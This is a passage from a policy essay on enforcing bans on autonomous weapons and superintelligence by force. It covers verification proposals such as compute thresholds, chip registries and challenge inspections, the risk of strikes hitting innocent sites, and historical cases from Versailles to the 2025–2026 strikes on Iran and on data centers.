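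A better definition would solve only part of the problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest extra oversight for any military system that needs machine learning to work and uses it to help choose targets or advise on lethal force, with or without human supervision. They list 26 existing or planned AI-enabled systems from nine countries, including Russia's Lancet munition and Project Maven, an American program that helps officers find targets. Their criterion is sensible for deciding which systems need more testing, but it would not work as a trigger for force, because most of the major military powers would be in violation as soon as the ban took effect. They also criticize an influential definition that is much narrower. It covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude most of the weapons now in use.

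### Proving that a person gave the order

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann belong to a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they concede that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They propose checking each attack instead, and requiring armies to keep proof that a person ordered it.

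The operator's console would save what the operator saw, a video of his hands on the controls, the commands he gave, and codes identifying him and his commander. A device called a glass box, whose design would be public, would compute a hash of this record, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone changed even one bit of the record. The box would store the hash with the time of the order. The army would keep the record, and inspectors would collect only the hashes, which reveal nothing about tactics.

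A second glass box on the weapon would receive the hash from the console and log the moment the weapon fired. Together, the two boxes would show whether the weapon had fired without an earlier order from a console. If villagers later said that a drone had chosen its victims by itself, the treaty's inspectors could ask the army for its record of that attack and check it against the hash to make sure the army had not rewritten it.

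This would detect a registered weapon that fired without orders or an army that falsified its records, but it would miss any weapon the army never registered. It would also have trouble detecting a tired operator who approves every target the software suggests, since his records would be in order. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine, but an investigator would have to guess from the video whether they had judged it independently.

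The war in Ukraine has exposed more difficulties. Many drones now destroy themselves when they attack, which would also destroy the box on the weapon. Both sides jam radio links, and a jammed drone cannot receive an order or a hash. Armies want autonomy most when links are jammed, so that is when they would be most tempted to leave the boxes off. The scheme would also require registering every drone, and Ukraine alone builds millions of them. *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* judged such schemes "extremely difficult and costly to enforce" when there were far fewer drones.

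The records also come too late for punishing development, because they exist only after an attack. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, accepts that verifying a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical, but thinks it may be possible to verify human control over each use of force. He expects the risk of exposure to deter states. Exposure could plausibly deter an army that cares about its reputation, without the need for airstrikes.

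Gubrud and Altmann rely on inspections and intelligence to catch developers earlier. They argue that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing in its autonomous mode, which a state would struggle to hide. Satellite images might well show a swarm of several hundred drones over a test range, but they could not show whether someone on the ground was approving the targets. A team testing one small drone in a field, or in a simulator, would attract no attention.

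### Other checks on a drone

Scharre and Lamberth consider four further kinds of check. Inspectors could examine the weapon's software, but they would miss an autonomous targeting program installed a week after their visit. They might also learn the weapon's weaknesses, which gives an army good reason to keep them out. Continuous monitoring of the software, or limits built into the hardware, might eventually solve the problem of later updates.

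States could also ban something visible. If they fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could forbid all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried, because inspectors could measure a missile more easily than they could check its warhead. Gubrud and Altmann think a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify. This is the best trigger anyone has proposed for autonomous weapons, but it would also ban the remotely piloted drones that both armies in Ukraine depend on, and a soldier could still arm a hobby drone by strapping a grenade to it.

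States could also regulate behaviour, such as how close an autonomous warship may come to other ships. Other navies would notice a violation at sea, but nobody would see one in a laboratory or in the software of a nuclear command post. Lastly, states could restrict the chips, but that works only if the weapon needs chips that are rare and easy to track. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia used a chip that anyone could buy.

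### Counting chips

Large-scale AI training is much more visible. Each Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a data center with 100,000 of them needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone. It also needs large power lines and cooling equipment that a satellite can spot. The chips also come from very few companies. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors used in them, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine essential to producing those processors.

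Their draft agreement therefore regulates computation. It requires approval for training at 10²² operations and bans it at 10²⁴. These thresholds fit its limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites, because a small cluster takes a long time to do a large amount of training. The table gives the drafters' estimates, which assume efficient use of the chips.

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach 10²² operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Chance of others finding the cluster |
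|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Poor |
| 100 | 1 day | 4 months | Poor below this size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably good |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Very good |

The row for 1,000 chips is the worrying one, because a hidden cluster of that size could break the ban in less than two weeks and the drafters don't know whether anyone would find it. But they set the ceiling below the level at which they expect AI to become dangerous, so one violation would probably not be a catastrophe.

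States would have 120 days to register their clusters. The drafters hope to have clusters with more than 10,000 chips monitored on the first day and those with more than 100 within 100 days, but they allow two years for the smallest. Investigators would compare the register with sales records and electricity use, interview technicians, and monitor the black market. Smuggling is a serious gap. The drafters estimate that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

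Satellite images can show where a data center is but not what its chips are doing. At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so a company with slow connections could still serve its customers but would find it very hard to train a new model.

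The draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, which a party can request if it has credible information. The host has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials may watch it and search anyone who leaves. Inspectors may make up to 20 such visits a year to one party's territory. The inspections should catch a hidden data center, because nobody can quietly remove thousands of chips in a day while officials watch the doors. They could miss a finished model that the developer had already copied elsewhere. Either superpower could also block a visit to its own site, because the Executive Council must agree to each one.

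Whistleblowers could reveal what a building is for. A secret data center needs researchers, electricians and suppliers, and some of them may fear superintelligence as much as the drafters do. The draft would cancel any secrecy agreement that stops them from reporting a violation, let them report anonymously, and offer them and their families asylum. Paying them as well might bring in more reports, but the drafters note that it could look like paying people to betray their countries. Whistleblowing would work worst against a small team committed to the project, or in a country that does not let its engineers leave.

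Most of these powers do not apply in a state that never joined the ban. The enforcer would have no right to inspect there and would have to rely on satellites, sales records, spies and defectors.

Companies could also let outsiders in voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* admits that the world cannot see inside AI labs, and announces a plan to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Such access would help a company that wants to be believed, but one that planned to cheat would not offer it. Watching only the famous labs would also miss most of the chips, since Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the leading developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power. The register would have to grow quickly too, because new AI computing capacity doubles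 every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

### Better algorithms

The drafters' main concern about their thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in two years, and 16 chips could train it in under three months. In a little over four years, training it would take fewer than 10²² operations, and nobody would have to report it.

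Progress can also come in jumps. One study estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a gain of about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery inside a secret project would give outsiders little warning.

The draft tries to prevent this by restricting research into better algorithms, but such research is much harder to detect than a data center. Its technical body could also lower the thresholds at short notice, but they would then cover smaller clusters, which are harder to find and more likely to belong to somebody harmless. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building already exceed the 16-chip limit. The drafters write that if progress continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

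A rough estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, supports the worry. It attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of all AI progress to better algorithms.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took roughly four times as much computation as the draft's ceiling allows. If the threefold yearly gain has continued, a developer could have trained an equally good model within the ceiling by the middle of 2026. The drafters set the ceiling low partly to allow for such progress, but that margin shrinks every year.

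A limit on training also ignores that a harmless model can become dangerous when its owner spends more on running it. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models a simulated hacking task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, none of the models it tested finished the task with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

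Some people would rather measure ability directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs set common limits based partly on loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), objects that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve scientific problems and write code. Pachocki meant the measure for labs that limit themselves. A foreign government could not determine a model's loss from satellite photographs, so loss would be a poor trigger for a strike.

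### How many strikes would hit innocent sites

Even fairly good intelligence produces many false alarms when most suspects are innocent. Suppose 5 of 50 suspected sites are doing forbidden work. Intelligence agencies flag 80 percent of those 5 sites, or 4, and 10 percent of the 45 innocent ones, or 4.5 on average. If a government bombed every flagged site, about 53 percent of its strikes would hit innocent sites, and one of the five real projects would continue.

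| Quality of the evidence | Real sites hit | Innocent sites hit | Share of strikes on innocent sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of real sites and 10% of innocent ones | 4 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Flags every real site and 10% of innocent ones | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| Flags 80% of real sites and 5% of innocent ones | 4 | 2.25 | 36% |
| Flags 80% of real sites and 1% of innocent ones | 4 | 0.45 | 10% |
| Two independent sources, each as good as in the first row, must agree | 3.2 | 0.45 | 12% |

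Detecting more of the real sites barely reduces the share of strikes that hit innocent ones. That share falls mainly when the agencies get better at ruling out innocent sites. A second source does this well if it is truly independent, but the agencies then miss more of the real sites. The share also depends on how many of the suspected sites are real. If only one of the 50 were, 86 percent of the strikes based on the evidence in the first row would hit innocent sites.

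Each mistaken strike would hit a country that had kept its word, and some of those countries have nuclear weapons. Someone as worried as Yudkowsky might still accept these odds, since what is built at one real site could kill everyone. But inspecting the eight or nine flagged sites first would do very little harm compared with a mistaken strike. In member countries, these inspections would usually fit within the agreement's limit of 20 visits, if the Executive Council approved them.

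For autonomous weapons, the innocent sites would be much harder to clear. A workshop that builds piloted drones has the same benches, cameras and motors as one that builds autonomous drones, and a large country may have hundreds of both. The agencies would probably do worse than in the first row of the table.

### Iraq in 2003

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 largely on the stated ground that it was hiding forbidden weapons. American intelligence agencies had judged in an October 2002 estimate that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, a search team of more than a thousand people found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program. An American presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had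 been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about these weapons.

Some of the evidence against Iraq involved equipment with more than one use. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of strong aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. Anyone enforcing a ban on autonomous weapons would similarly have to guess the purpose of a shipment of processors or a half-built data center.

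The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mostly from one man, an Iraqi engineer in Germany with the codename Curveball, whom American analysts could not question directly. He later admitted that he had lied. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council that other sources confirmed the story, but one of them was a defector whom American military intelligence had already labelled a fabricator, so their apparent agreement added almost no evidence. A whistleblower from an AI lab who wanted asylum, or revenge on a former employer, could mislead an enforcer in the same way.

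Analysts also expected to find a hidden program. They had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to repeat the mistake, so when Iraq could not account for old weapons, they took this as a sign of concealment. Because so many chips are smuggled, a government that honestly could not account for several thousand of them might look just as guilty.

Better intelligence might not have prevented the war, because the Bush administration had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein. But inspections offered a better check than intelligence. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found that one type of Iraqi missile flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq had destroyed about 70 of these missiles under the inspectors' supervision by the time they left. They found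 no sign of a revived nuclear program. Their chief, Hans Blix, asked for a few more months but did not get them.

The United States occupied Iraq and could search wherever it liked, which is how it learned that the country had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. A government that bombed a data center would have only photographs of the ruins, and might never find out if it had been wrong to think autonomous weapons were being developed there.

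## What happened when states enforced arms limits by force

People who want a ban on superintelligence backed by force and people who think force would be a disaster both cite past attacks on weapons programs. They mostly cite the same few cases, nearly all involving nuclear or chemical weapons. No state has openly bombed another for trying to build superintelligence, or for developing autonomous weapons outside a war, so anyone who uses this history has to argue by analogy from nuclear and chemical programs to software.

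### Germany between the wars

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade Germany to have tanks, submarines, military aircraft or poison gas. A commission of Allied officers checked compliance for about seven years. German officials often obstructed the commission, but it still supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles, so for a while the limits worked fairly well.

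The Allies also punished Germany by occupying more of it. In March 1921 they took Düsseldorf and two nearby towns, mainly because of unpaid reparations. In January 1923 France and Belgium occupied the whole Ruhr after Germany fell behind on deliveries of coal and timber. Britain disapproved. German workers went on strike, the government printed money to support them, and bad inflation became hyperinflation. More than a hundred people died during the occupation, and Germany stopped cooperating with the arms inspectors for much of that year.

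The commission left in January 1927, although Germany had not fully complied. By then the German army was training pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors had no right to go, and it later trained tank crews near Kazan.

Hitler announced in March 1935 that he was bringing back conscription. Britain, France and Italy protested, but three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build warships beyond the limits set by the Treaty of Versailles. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarized. Article 44 already defined such a move as a "hostile act" against the signatories, which gave them a clear ground for war of the kind Yudkowsky proposes. France did nothing. Its generals overestimated the German force, and its government would not act without Britain, where many people thought the Germans were only reclaiming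 their own territory.

Supporters of force can fairly say that a French advance in 1936 might have stopped Hitler with little fighting. But the reasons France did not advance would apply to other bans too. The victors had imposed the limits on one country, and by the time of the worst violations, much of the public in the enforcing countries thought the limits were unfair. A ban on superintelligence that the United States and China imposed on everyone else might look just as unfair after fifteen years.

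### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect the rest. Violators would face "condign punishments", and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was running.

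The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the Baruch Plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Dean Acheson, an American official who had overseen an earlier version without the punishments, thought the clause added nothing and would probably ensure a Soviet refusal. He was right that it added little, because punishing the Soviet Union would have meant fighting it, whatever the voting rules. The refusal probably had deeper causes, since Stalin wanted a bomb and was unlikely to let foreigners run his uranium mines. The companion draft on superintelligence, which lets a majority of its council outvote a great power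 on most questions, would face the same difficulty.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it up. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician died. Israel claimed self-defence, saying that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs.

In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack, said Iraq was entitled to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to inspectors. Iraq, unlike Israel, was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American government voted in favour and, according to Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026), argued that a state's capacity "to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify force. It also delayed some aircraft deliveries to Israel for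 a couple of months. Israel paid no redress and kept its sites closed to inspectors.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using Iraqi sources, found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq's nuclear work was drifting before the attack, with no firm decision to build a weapon, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making one. Afterwards Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons program with far more money and staff. His government released its leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on enriching uranium. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

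Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence partly supports them, because enrichment was a slower and harder route than plutonium from a reactor. But the strike also gave Saddam a reason to pursue enrichment seriously and in secret. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the Gulf War began in January 1991, and UN inspectors later found more than twenty. The inspectors ended the program while a defeated Iraq was under sanctions, and searches after the 2003 invasion confirmed that it had ended.

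### Syria's reactor and its chemical weapons

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the desert near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, quickly cleared the ruins, and did not retaliate. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN, concluded that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor. American officials said North Korea had helped to build it.

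Israel's strike on Syria's reactor is the strongest example in favor of preventive force. It destroyed the reactor before it started operating, few people died, and there is no public evidence that Syria tried to build another. Islamic State later captured the area. The strike had no better legal basis than the one on Osirak, but almost nobody complained, partly because Israel did not boast and Syria did not want to admit what it had lost. Syria also had only a single building and depended on foreign help for it, while Iraq's program after 1981 had many buildings and its own engineers.

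The later American strikes on Syria punished the use of chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under an American threat of attack and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some back. In April 2017, after a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it said the planes had flown from. A year later, after a chlorine attack in Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites. One was a research center at Barzeh, where international inspectors had found no sign of forbidden work in 2017.

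Britain offered the fullest legal justification, arguing that a state may use force to relieve extreme humanitarian distress if nothing else would work and the force is strictly limited to that purpose. D'Alessandra (2026) calls this view an outlier in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, a Carnegie Endowment study of the 2026 Iran war. Even if other governments accepted it, it would not justify attacking a laboratory that develops autonomous weapons, because nobody is in distress until somebody uses the weapons.

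Syrian forces seem to have carried out no more large nerve gas attacks after the strikes of April 2018, although the United States accused them of using chlorine again in 2019. The strikes may have helped, but the government was also winning the war by then and needed gas less. The strikes did not end the program. After the government fell in December 2024, inspectors said Syria might have more than a hundred chemical weapons sites.

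### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Iran's nuclear program was much larger than Syria's or Iraq's, and inspectors knew a good deal about it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by mid-June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. No other country without nuclear weapons has made uranium enriched to that level. Weapons usually need about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is already done at 60. With further enrichment, the stock would be enough for about ten bombs.

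On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors check its nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day. On 22 June American bombers dropped the largest conventional bombs in their arsenal on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and the United States also attacked nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting stopped on 24 June. Iran reported more than 1,000 dead, including leading nuclear scientists whom Israel had targeted. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

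The board had criticized Iran, but neither it nor the Security Council had authorized an attack. The United States told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel.

Estimates of the damage differed widely. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. Some of the disagreement was about whether to measure the time needed to rebuild the plants or to make one bomb. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, and rebuilding them would take a long time. But Iran might need much less time to make one bomb if it still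 had its uranium enriched to 60 percent and a small hidden plant. In November, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that because of the attacks, Iran was not enriching uranium anywhere.

On 2 July 2025, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September it agreed in Cairo on a procedure for letting inspectors back in. On 20 November the agency's board demanded information about Iran's uranium, and Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

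### The war of 2026

The United States and Iran negotiated indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with IAEA head Rafael Grossi advising on inspections. The Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

This time the targets went far beyond the nuclear program. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The U.S. State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) lists the aims as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and preventing it from ever having nuclear weapons. According to D'Alessandra, American officials also spoke at times of changing the regime and protecting Iranian protesters. Article XII of the draft superintelligence agreement bans this kind of expansion, but governments would have to obey the ban in the middle of a war.

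The nuclear sites attacked included some that Israel and the United States had already bombed. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water for reactors. Iran also reported four attacks on the Bushehr nuclear power plant site, where the IAEA found damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. A direct hit on a working reactor could have spread radioactive material across the Gulf. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) also reports that the attackers struck a centrifuge factory at Karaj for the second time.

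Iran retaliated against Israel, American bases, and Gulf states that had not joined the war. It closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping, which sent oil prices up sharply. By the end of March, nearly 2,000 people had died across the region, including at least 13 American service members. A few weeks later, Just Security wrote of thousands dead and millions displaced.

#### The American legal case

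On 10 March the United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence and in defence of Israel (McBrien 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*). The State Department's legal adviser gave the full argument on 21 April. He said that the United States, Israel and Iran had been in a continuing armed conflict since at least June 2025, because of earlier attacks by Iran and the groups it supports. He argued that if the conflict had never ended, the February attack was a continuation of it and needed no new justification.

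Just Security replies that the administration itself had announced the end of the June war, and that a continuing conflict does not settle who attacked first. Russia, for example, was already fighting in eastern Ukraine before 2022, and hardly anybody thinks this made the full invasion lawful. These are strong objections. If governments accepted the American argument, one exchange of fire could give either side a reason to attack years later.

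The memorandum does not rely on the claim that an Iranian attack was imminent, but it argues in a footnote that a country cannot be required to wait until a hostile state has a nuclear missile "ready to launch". It says the last effective chance to defend a population comes before the enemy has the weapon. People who want to bomb a data center to prevent superintelligence reason similarly. Tellingly, a government willing to fight a major war over a weapons program preferred to rest its case on something else. Three weeks before the memorandum, D'Alessandra wrote that most experts in international law rejected most of the administration's justifications for the war.

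#### The memorandum and the talks

Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April, and the US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. In it, Iran repeated its promise never to build or buy nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to lift its sanctions. The two countries also agreed to settle what would happen to Iran's enriched uranium, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision as the minimum. They gave themselves 60 days, extendable by agreement, to negotiate the rest. The ceasefire broke down within about two weeks, after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* reports that the deadline passed without a deal.

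After two bombing campaigns, the United States was bargaining for inspectors to supervise Iran's uranium. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran had kept no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to less than 4 percent, and inspectors had confirmed its compliance. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. Critics of the deal rightly objected that its main limits would eventually have expired. But while it lasted, it limited Iran's stockpile better than the bombing has, as far as anyone can tell.

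### What inspectors can see now

The IAEA still does not know where the uranium is. The table compares what the agency knew just before the first attack with what it knew in late 2026.

| | Before 13 June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg, nearly all of it verified | Amount and location unknown |
| Three enrichment plants known to be operating | Open to inspectors | Destroyed or badly damaged, closed to inspectors |
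| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared on 12 June, visit planned for 13 June | Exact location and condition unknown |
| Workshops that make centrifuges | Closed to inspectors since February 2021 | Still closed |
| Bushehr power plant | Open to inspectors | Open to inspectors |

The inspectors' view was already incomplete before the bombing, as the row on workshops shows. Iran had restricted them in 2021, and the agency had long-standing questions about undeclared material. Iran chose to keep them out after the bombing, in breach of its obligations, but the attacks gave it the reason, and they began on the morning inspectors were due to visit the Isfahan plant.

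Much of the missing uranium may be in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic around the entrance, which could mean that Iran is moving material or only repairing or guarding the site. The Institute for Science and International Security says some of the uranium may also be buried at Fordow, a tunnel site at Natanz or nearby Pickaxe Mountain. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but not let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

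On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". A week earlier Trump had said the United States did not need a deal and had told Vice President JD Vance, who had worked on the talks, to focus on domestic crime. Vance had blamed the war for the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. Araghchi said Iran saw no need to meet the Americans for now, though mediators were still working, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

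Trump maintains that bombing was "the only answer" in the long term. The evidence in favour of bombing is that Iran has lost its main nuclear plants and many experts, and nobody has shown that it has built a bomb since. But the attackers set out to remove a danger, and a year and a half later they cannot say whether Iran could still make ten bombs. If some of Iran's leaders were unsure about wanting a bomb, two wars and the killing of a supreme leader have probably weakened their position.

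### Data centers in the war

Iran attacked data centers in this war, apparently the first time anyone had deliberately bombed commercial ones. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI. Kahn (2026), however, counts Bahrain among the sites Iran struck, in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region.

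Iranian media said the attacks were meant to find out how the sites supported enemy armies and spies. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, but RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings were doing military work. RUSI suggests Iran also wanted to frighten investors and make the war felt in the Gulf. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain in response to American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Amazon's public status page did not confirm the claim, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

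Computing sites in Iran were also attacked. On 11 March a missile destroyed what Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) describes as a bank's digital security center. Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) calls the target an administrative building.

The attack that came closest to AI development hit Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, Iran's leading engineering school, on 6 April. The airstrike destroyed the school's computing center, including servers and decades of research data, according to a statement by the university's president (2026). Iranian state media said the center supported the country's AI platform (The New Arab, *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*, 2026). The blast damaged buildings that housed an AI center but killed nobody, according to Hearst (2026).

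Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike on Sharif, and nobody has explained why it was a target. A student newsletter said that the damaged parts of the campus had housed drone research, and the United States, the European Union and Britain had already sanctioned the university over its military and nuclear links, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026). The attacker may therefore have been targeting Iran's AI work, drones, missiles or universities in general. Even some opponents of the Iranian government condemned the attack and said it would help the regime's propaganda. Anyone who bombed a real AI project to enforce a ban would also have to persuade people that they had not simply attacked a university.

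### When attacks work, and which states suffer them

There are few cases so far, and governments choose them for their drama. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the American political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for a pattern in attacks on other countries' nuclear programs from 1941 to 2000, including attacks that states seriously considered as well as those they carried out. Many of the actual attacks, such as the Allied raids on a heavy water plant in Norway and Iraq's bombing of Bushehr in the 1980s, happened during wars already under way.

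Researchers found that a state was more likely to attack another country, or consider it, if the two had fought before, if their foreign policy interests were very different, and if the other country was highly autocratic. States that felt threatened enough were willing to attack even when they expected serious consequences for themselves.

Their later article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), finds that attacks sometimes slowed programs down. An attack could delay a program if it destroyed a facility that the program needed and could not easily replace, and if the attacker knew where the important facilities were. The 2007 attack on Syria met both conditions. The second condition did not hold for Iraq's secret program in 1991, and it does not hold for Iran's uranium now. These findings are tentative because there have been few attacks, and governments tend to attack when they expect success.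 The average result therefore probably overstates how well force would work against targets that governments had decided to leave alone.

States left several nuclear programs alone. The United States considered attacking China's program before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Indian leaders considered attacking Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the early 1980s but did not do so. India and Pakistan both tested bombs in 1998, and the American sanctions that followed were mostly gone within a few years. In 2008 the United States opened civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and they still exchange lists of them every January.

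In June 1994 the United States prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. But it feared that an attack might start a war that could kill enormous numbers of people in South Korea, so it made a deal that froze the reactor for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. It now has perhaps 50 warheads, and no country has bombed it.

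This record is evidence against the claim that force upholds the norm against nuclear weapons, because attacks have depended much more on whether the target was weak and hostile to the attacker than on whether it had violated the norm. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has attacked three countries that had joined it. Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, but so was North Korea in the 1990s, and the two differed mainly in their ability to retaliate. Governments could reasonably conclude that they are in most danger before they finish a bomb, and that they should finish it quickly.

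Force may still have stopped particular countries. Without the 2007 strike, Syria might have had a bomb during its civil war. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons efforts under American pressure, and South Africa dismantled finished bombs, all without an airstrike. Bombing can also weaken the norm against attacking peaceful nuclear facilities, which the IAEA's member states have declared a violation of international law. And a country that expects to be bombed after inspections has less reason to allow them.

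### From a reactor to a data center or a drone factory

Like a reactor, a large AI data center is easy to find and depends on parts that few companies make. It may be easier to disable than a reactor, because its cooling units and generators stand outside the main halls. Kahn quotes a Carnegie researcher, Sam Winter-Levy, who says that destroying some of the chillers can take a site offline. Bombing a data center would not release radiation. If the attacker's coalition also controlled the supply of chips, the owner might need years to replace the lost hardware, so a strike could considerably delay a superintelligence project.

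The bigger problem is that the owner could move or copy its work. After the Iranian attacks, Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and many could because cloud services are built for it. A huge training run would be harder to move, but the developer may already have copied a finished model elsewhere. Enforcers have lost track of 440 kilograms of uranium, but Iran cannot duplicate it the way a developer can copy a model.

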